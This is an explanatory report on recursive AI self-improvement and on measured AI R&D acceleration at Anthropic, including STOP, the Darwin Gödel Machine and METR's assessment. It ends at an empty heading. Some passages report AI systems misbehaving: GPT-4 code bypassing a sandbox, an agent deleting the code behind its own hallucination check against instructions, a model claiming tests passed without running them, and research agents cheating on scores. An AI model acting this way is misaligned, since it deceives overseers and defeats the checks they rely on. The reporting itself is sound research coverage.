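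The actual gain has probably been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and his colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold increase would be a gain of about 9% per point.

This leaves little margin. The calculation uses an *r* of 1, but with the estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8% a point, and the loop might already have passed it. The gain from each point is probably also rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

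## 2023 to 2026: language models that improve themselves

Economic models of the feedback loop treat AI software as a single quantity, *A*, but researchers have used language models to improve one part of an AI system at a time: the scaffold, the training data and weights, the algorithms used in training and, most recently, the research itself.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

A language model often does better when an ordinary program calls it several times and picks the best answer. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, pointed out that writing such a program is a programming task, so the model could do it. They started with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version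 by how well it improved solutions to a test problem that involved finding a hidden rule from partly wrong data.

With OpenAI's GPT-4, the improver got better over the first three rounds. GPT-4 added standard search methods, such as keeping several promising solutions and combining them. One rewritten improver also beat the original on five new problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

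With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse. Even with GPT-4, a round could lower the improver's performance, because an improver that is better at the test problem is not necessarily better at rewriting itself. Some of GPT-4's code also bypassed a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have needed a proof that each change was worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests it:

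1. The run starts with one simple agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a program that lets the model run commands and view or overwrite files.
2. The system keeps an archive of every working agent so far, and picks one as the parent of a new version.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
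5. The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. The most promising agents try 200 in all.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents with high scores and few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children is less than half as likely to be picked as one that solves 40% and has none. This helped because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system that built only on its best agent so far would have abandoned that line.

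The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as the score of the best open-source agent designed by people. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing one piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

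The improvements carried over to other models and to a second test, Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages:

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, same agents with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
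| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the original scaffold, but much better with the evolved one. Scaffolds and models can therefore improve each other's results.

Part of the rise in scores in such experiments is luck, because picking the highest scorer out of dozens of agents favours those that happened to do well. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% of the full set.

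To test whether the recursion mattered, Zhang and her colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The result is good evidence that better agents made better changes, though some of the full system's advantage may come from extra spending. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

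### How it gamed its own check

The same team also used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation got very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed without running any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem, partly by deleting the invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect imitated tool use.

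Lenat had the same trouble with Eurisko's heuristic H59, which took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and he responded by making part of the program unchangeable. Zhang and her colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. But even with the code hidden, the agents could still cheat by changing the log that the check relied on.

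### The 2026 successors

Several later systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly by changing how it chooses a parent agent or what it learns from. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well may not produce good descendants.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence used for each edit. An agent that learns from one failure can't easily tell a general weakness from bad luck on that task. The system can compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If an agent fails two unrelated tasks because it never ran the tests, the common cause is much easier to see. With a small open model, Qwen3.6, the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model's weights.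 The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores leave little room for further gains on Polyglot.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the step that decides what to improve, and the agents could not change it. Agents that got better at programming got better at improving themselves, but only because self-improvement was a programming task. Getting better at a task like writing poetry would not have had that effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limits. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and can rewrite both.

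Researchers let hyperagents practise predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing the rewards that train a simulated robot to walk. They then froze the part that makes improvements and gave it 50 rounds on an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best resulting agent scored 0.63. With an untrained improver, the score stayed at zero.

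This suggests that the hyperagents had learned something general about making improvements. For example, they had built a tool for tracking results and a memory for storing lessons from earlier versions. But the jump from zero looks bigger than it is, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format.

The advantage also faded when the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds. Those with earlier practice reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice gave them a head start but did not clearly lead to better final results. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

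In November 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* examined whether agents could choose which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without testing the new versions on tasks. Skipping the tests would save a lot of money. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so tests probably accounted for most of the $22,000 cost. However, skipping them would also remove the main outside check on whether a change helped.

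### Why scaffold loops level off

The simplest reason that gains per round must eventually shrink is that the tests have a top score. An agent that solves 50% of a test can gain at most another 50 percentage points, however many rounds it runs. This limit comes from the test, so a harder one might show further progress.

The weights set a more important limit. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, expect a ceiling on progress as long as the weights stay the same, much as Ord does. They add that progress may speed up for a while first, because a new tool can make further improvements possible, for instance by letting the agent check changes it couldn't check before.

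Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In their tests, a coding agent gained less and less from each round of revising its work. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one step to the next. But it fell for programmers before AI tools existed too, so frozen weights may not be the cause. To help settle the question, Bobadilla-Suarez and his colleagues proposed keeping the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they did not run this experiment.

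Running more copies of the agent doesn't raise the maximum performance much either. When 30 agents built on models from the same family attempted 55 tasks, there were 23 that most of the agents failed. A majority vote would therefore get those 23 wrong.

Some scaffold gains may not need self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents made several attempts at each task and chose among them, which anyone can do with more compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) set out to compare the approaches at equal budgets. According to *Dalek* (2026), scaffold evolution did not consistently beat using more compute on each task, and its gains carried over only partly to new tasks. Better editing tools are a real improvement, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 20% to 50% they explain.

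### Training on its own output

Changing a model's weights would raise the limit on what it can do, and its own output is the easiest training data to get. In 2024, researchers at Meta tried self-rewarding training, in which a model wrote several answers to each question and graded them itself. Training then made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had graded highly. Because the same weights wrote and graded the answers, training could improve both its answers and its grading. The model got better over three rounds.

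But the grades were only the model's own judgments. If it grades long, confident answers higher, training will make its answers longer and more confident, and its grades will rise whether or not the answers improve. Chen and colleagues list this as a characteristic failure of self-rewarding loops.

Training a model on its own output can also make it forget rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data and writes 1,000 documents to train the next, the fact has about a 73% chance of disappearing within five generations. Common facts survive much longer, so the output gradually becomes more uniform. This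 process, called model collapse, resembles the degeneration that Salvaggio worried about. Keeping human-written documents in the training data mostly prevents it, because they reintroduce rare facts.

A checker solves the grading problem by adding information the model lacks. Suppose a model gets a type of math problem right one time in five. If it makes ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one is right, and a program that has the answer can pick out the correct attempts. Training on those makes the model more likely to succeed next time. Without the checker, four fifths of the training examples would be wrong. This is why AI companies prefer problems with checkable answers.

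Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided judgment of itself at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated more improvement where the feedback is stronger. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation, models that revised their drafts improved the fluency but did much less to fix mistakes in meaning.

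Even with a perfect checker, the loop runs out of useful problems, because a model learns little from problems it always solves and nothing from those it never solves. Somebody must keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

AI systems can also choose training methods. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion weights, using the results of each round to plan the next. After four rounds, the model's benchmark scores had improved modestly.

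### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a 23% faster way to do a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

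A model had therefore helped speed up the training of its successors, though only slightly. Judging from the two figures, the operation took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If each round of this loop saved another 1%, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds.

This kind of loop is unlikely to go wrong, because a program can measure exactly how fast another program runs and whether its output is correct. But each target can be improved only so far, so AlphaEvolve needs new bottlenecks to keep going, and people chose this one. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, July 2026) described a similar general situation, in which no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, but AI could already optimise small parts of its own software.

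### Anthropic's automated researchers

Finding better training methods is a broader task than speeding up a known operation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the AI safety problem of how well a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

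A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up only as good as its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four of the best existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents could write code, run experiments, share findings on a forum and ask a server to score their ideas. After five more days, they reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000.

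The result is impressive, but the comparison is unequal. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Anthropic also chose the problem because it had a single, objective score, which most safety problems lack.

When all nine agents started without any direction, they quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Giving each a different, vague starting point worked much better, but prescribing the steps of the research made the results worse.

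The methods did not transfer consistently. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, and with a simple scoring method, so a better trial might have succeeded. Anthropic also concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

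Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another found that it could run the programs it was supposed to judge and see whether they worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

In a follow-up in August, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. This time the results held up better. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

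### Research without a score

Much AI research has no score to optimise. Somebody has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do this kind of work, using "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

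Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never really changed direction after that, and spent less than half of their model budget.

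The agents had to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The reviewers' judgments were fairly good, but the agents failed to act on them and mostly just added caveats. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist whom Schlak interviewed, argues that the main gap in self-improving AI is instead verification, since the models can't judge their own results well enough.

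Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, but in November 2026 Epoch AI still found models relying on their first attempts.

Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough in peer review to be accepted. This is weak evidence of research ability. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

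### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments, seems to show the opposite. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes the code and runs it, and the model uses the results to choose the next one. The models worked on eight problems, such as selecting training data for a language model, with up to 40 hours on one AI chip for each. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

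The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match a result that took them 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did.

This matters for the compute bottleneck because, in this test, choosing better experiments has the same effect as having a faster chip. The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach good results, has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have not accelerated and still double about every 14.6 months.

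This success differs from the rejected papers mainly in the type of problem. In TasteVal, people chose the question and the model got a score after each submission, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues used, so ordinary progress may explain part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues plan to rerun the shadow evaluations with newer models, which would help separate the two explanations.

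### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in October 2026 that the idea of an AI producing better and better AIs by itself was "nonsense". He said that programs have improved through feedback for decades, but that real recursion would also require a system to improve its own training and hardware, and "test it exhaustively in real world settings".

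His point about training is already partly out of date, because AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents both improved training methods, though only on a small scale or on small models. A self-improvement loop can start without better hardware, since software can improve on existing chips, but it needs better hardware to continue for a long time.

The point about testing is the strongest. The scaffold, training and research loops all did best where a test was quick and reliable. Where the test was weaker, the systems cheated or stopped improving, and Anthropic's best method scored 0.97 on small models but gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Real-world testing is also slow, which limits how short a generation can be. But models don't have to be tested "exhaustively" to improve. AI companies have never done that, and each generation has still been better than the last.

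## 2025 to 2026: how much AI speeds up its own development

TasteVal measured how well a model chooses experiments, not how much such models speed up AI development across a whole company. The easiest way to estimate that speedup is to ask the people who do the work, but METR found in 2025 that their answers can be unreliable.

METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from mature open-source projects they knew well, usually after about five years of working on them. METR randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each task. When they were, the programmers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19%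 longer with AI. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is only of historical interest. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, METR could not repeat the trial in 2026 because developers preferred to work with AI. METR (2026) instead asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and they reported roughly a twofold gain.

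The 2025 error matters for interpreting answers like these. The programmers had done the tasks themselves, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made an error of the same size, their twofold gain would really be about 1.3-fold. Their error need not be the same size, though. Kwa thinks that part of the 2025 error came from inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply to people who use them all day.

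### Anthropic's figures

Most of the public evidence about AI speeding up AI research has come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In an October securities filing, the company reported a share of over 90% for September.

These shares measure how much of the code Claude wrote, but not how much time that saved. If Claude wrote every line and engineers spent all the time they saved checking the code, the company would be no faster. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

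Code merged per engineer seems closer to a measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In the October filing, Anthropic gave a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter.

Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new lines are as good as the old ones. In a standard economic model, output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, because the other half of the job hasn't sped up.

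Kwa's estimate stays between 2.6 and 3.1 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work, such as thinking and writing. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would soon have all the code they need. They would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free most of their coding time for other things. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly the whole day coding, and a fourfold speedup in coding would explain the eightfold increase.

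His assumption that the lines are equally good is much weaker, for several reasons:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With the middle of that range, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for research output to about 2.
- People write code that they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.
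- Programming with AI can be fun, so people may do more of it than is useful.

Kwa settled on about 2.5 times for the effect of coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

If researchers are 2.5 times as productive, the company progresses less than 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. By that rule, progress is 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive, and twice as fast when they are 3.5 times as productive.

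By the same arithmetic, the 45-fold increase in code would make progress 2.8 times as fast. But in August, in the middle of that quarter, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Many of the new lines are therefore probably worth much less than the old ones.

### Surveys, tests and the share of work AI leads

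In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research employees how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. Their median estimate was a fourfold gain, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey was little evidence either way, because it had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, for other reasons, that the risk from this model was very low.

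Tests of specific skills avoid the problem of self-reports. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs got 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast, which shows that Claude is far better at this kind of work.

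Deciding what to try next is a different skill. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice while working with Claude, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can apparently help a researcher who is about to make a mistake, but would make good decisions worse if they replaced the researcher.

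In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rated its AI research and development work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

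Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard way to make such measurements and that they rely on AI to judge AI's work. The 26% is a share of the work, not a speedup. If AI finished that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double its overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. The increase since February is more informative than the level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

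OpenAI has the same ambition but has given fewer numbers. It says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but a target date is not evidence of how fast the company is moving now. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in early September OpenAI described its work on automating research and disclosed that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in.

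### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from outsiders who saw Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation from August 12 to October 29.

How much AI speeds up its own development matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold, and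 invited METR to check.

METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and counts of code. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR worked from records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

For its main measurement, METR plotted each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index against time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At this rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

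Three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October were better than anything the public had seen, and they stayed on the steeper line. From public models alone, you could argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with Mythos Preview, and then went back to its old pace, which would lift the line once without making it steeper. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

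The 1.9 is less precise than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks in its benchmarks. Going from 90% to 95% on a test, for example, is a larger improvement if the extra tasks were much harder than if they were only slightly harder. Changing this assumption gives very different results, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about as well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of these results, along with a lower estimate from an analysis that included other companies' models.

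| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most METR staff on the project, using all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

### What caused the speedup

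METR had Anthropic's training figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the steeper line. Anthropic trains its models with more and more compute, but this could make the line steeper only if compute grew faster than before. If it tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would push the scores up equally in both periods.

Other factors could have started the acceleration, such as new data, a research breakthrough or hiring. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR gave these factors less weight for the current pace because they might have started the speedup but would not have kept it going for a year. METR concluded that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration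 by October 2026.

If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of the 80% is that without AI's help, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now they try many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, people who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the staff overestimated AI's benefit as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, the figure would be about 8. Even an eightfold gain in their productivity would not make the company 8 times as fast,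 since a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for chips and may not find anything useful.

METR found that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, with only early signs of fully autonomous contributions. It saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

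### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Not everyone on the METR team agreed with that judgment.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. In the full text of his reply, carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and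 that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical methods, which competitors could copy. It is less convincing for overall estimates, since publishing a speedup of "roughly two" in August would not have shown competitors how to go faster. Anthropic told the public that month that the speedup had not reached a factor of 2, when its private estimate was just below 2. In the private version of its report, Anthropic added that a speedup above 2 was plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk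 of catastrophe from them was low.

METR also says that it might have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index consists of well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a marking scheme can check. AI companies can train on such tasks most easily, and Anthropic's version of the index contains tests that Anthropic selected. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, agents did better at the engineering than at the open-ended research.

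Another reason is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025. Suppose that its models gained 6 points a year on some index while the best models from all companies gained 9, and that Anthropic's models now gain 12. Anthropic's pace would have doubled, but it would be only 1.3 times the field's earlier pace. Some of the speedup would then come from Anthropic ending a slow period. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with other companies' models is consistent with this, though 1.4 would still be a large increase in pace.

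The errors could also go the other way. METR noted evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

Anthropic also had money at stake. It was preparing to list its shares, possibly in the largest offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But a finding that the company had crossed its own danger threshold appeals to them less, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. METR's independence reduces the concern about bias. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It had sole control of its conclusions but could not control the data it received.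 Nobody has reported any sign that Anthropic tampered with the data, and the company conceded in its October filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. This is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but the low end of its range falls well short of a doubling. The evidence that Anthropic's test scores are rising faster is fairly strong, because the unreleased models followed the steeper trend. The claim that AI caused most of the change is plausible but depends much more on redacted evidence and METR's judgment.

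### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

A company could become twice as fast because of AI and then stay at that speed for years, unless each improvement in AI more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose AI's help now lets Anthropic make progress twice as fast as before. Today's measurements would be the same whether that help stays at its present level or grows. If it stays the same, the next eight years' worth of progress at the old pace will take four years. If every two years' worth of progress makes the company another 50% faster, the same eight years' worth will take about 29 months (12 months for the first two years' worth, 8 for the next two, then about 5, then under 4), and the pace will keep rising.

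Tom Davidson, an economist of AI who helped to model networks of feedback loops, separates the possibilities by following the loop one step at a time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. He thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large increase in useful labour.
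2. More labour increases the total research effort, even if the number of chips stays the same. Here he changed his mind only a little. A doubling from extra labour rules out the view that compute was already a tight limit, but the limit could still appear later, when labour is even more plentiful.
3. More research effort produces better AI. Some of the recent progress came from improvements that turned out to be easier than expected, particularly in reinforcement learning, so he now thinks this link is somewhat stronger too.

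Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion afterwards is moderately more likely. In a revised version published six days later, he stressed that many people had noticed only the first conclusion.

It is hardest to tell from Anthropic's data how progress would change with a fixed supply of chips. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the effective research input by about 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's rule. If some of the new methods work only in larger models, progress would slow once the chip supply stopped growing, however much labour AI provided.

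## 2025 to 2026: why forecasts of the date disagree

METR estimated that AI has already made Anthropic about twice as fast. Published forecasts of when AI systems will do the whole job of building their successors run from 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they also put dates on different events, as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did before them.

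| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (April 2025) | AI that outperforms the best human programmers, then superintelligence within the year | 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues (September 2026) | AI that completes research projects taking people several months | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (June 2026) | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
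| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (June 2026) | The same | 2050 |

### How the forecasters got their dates

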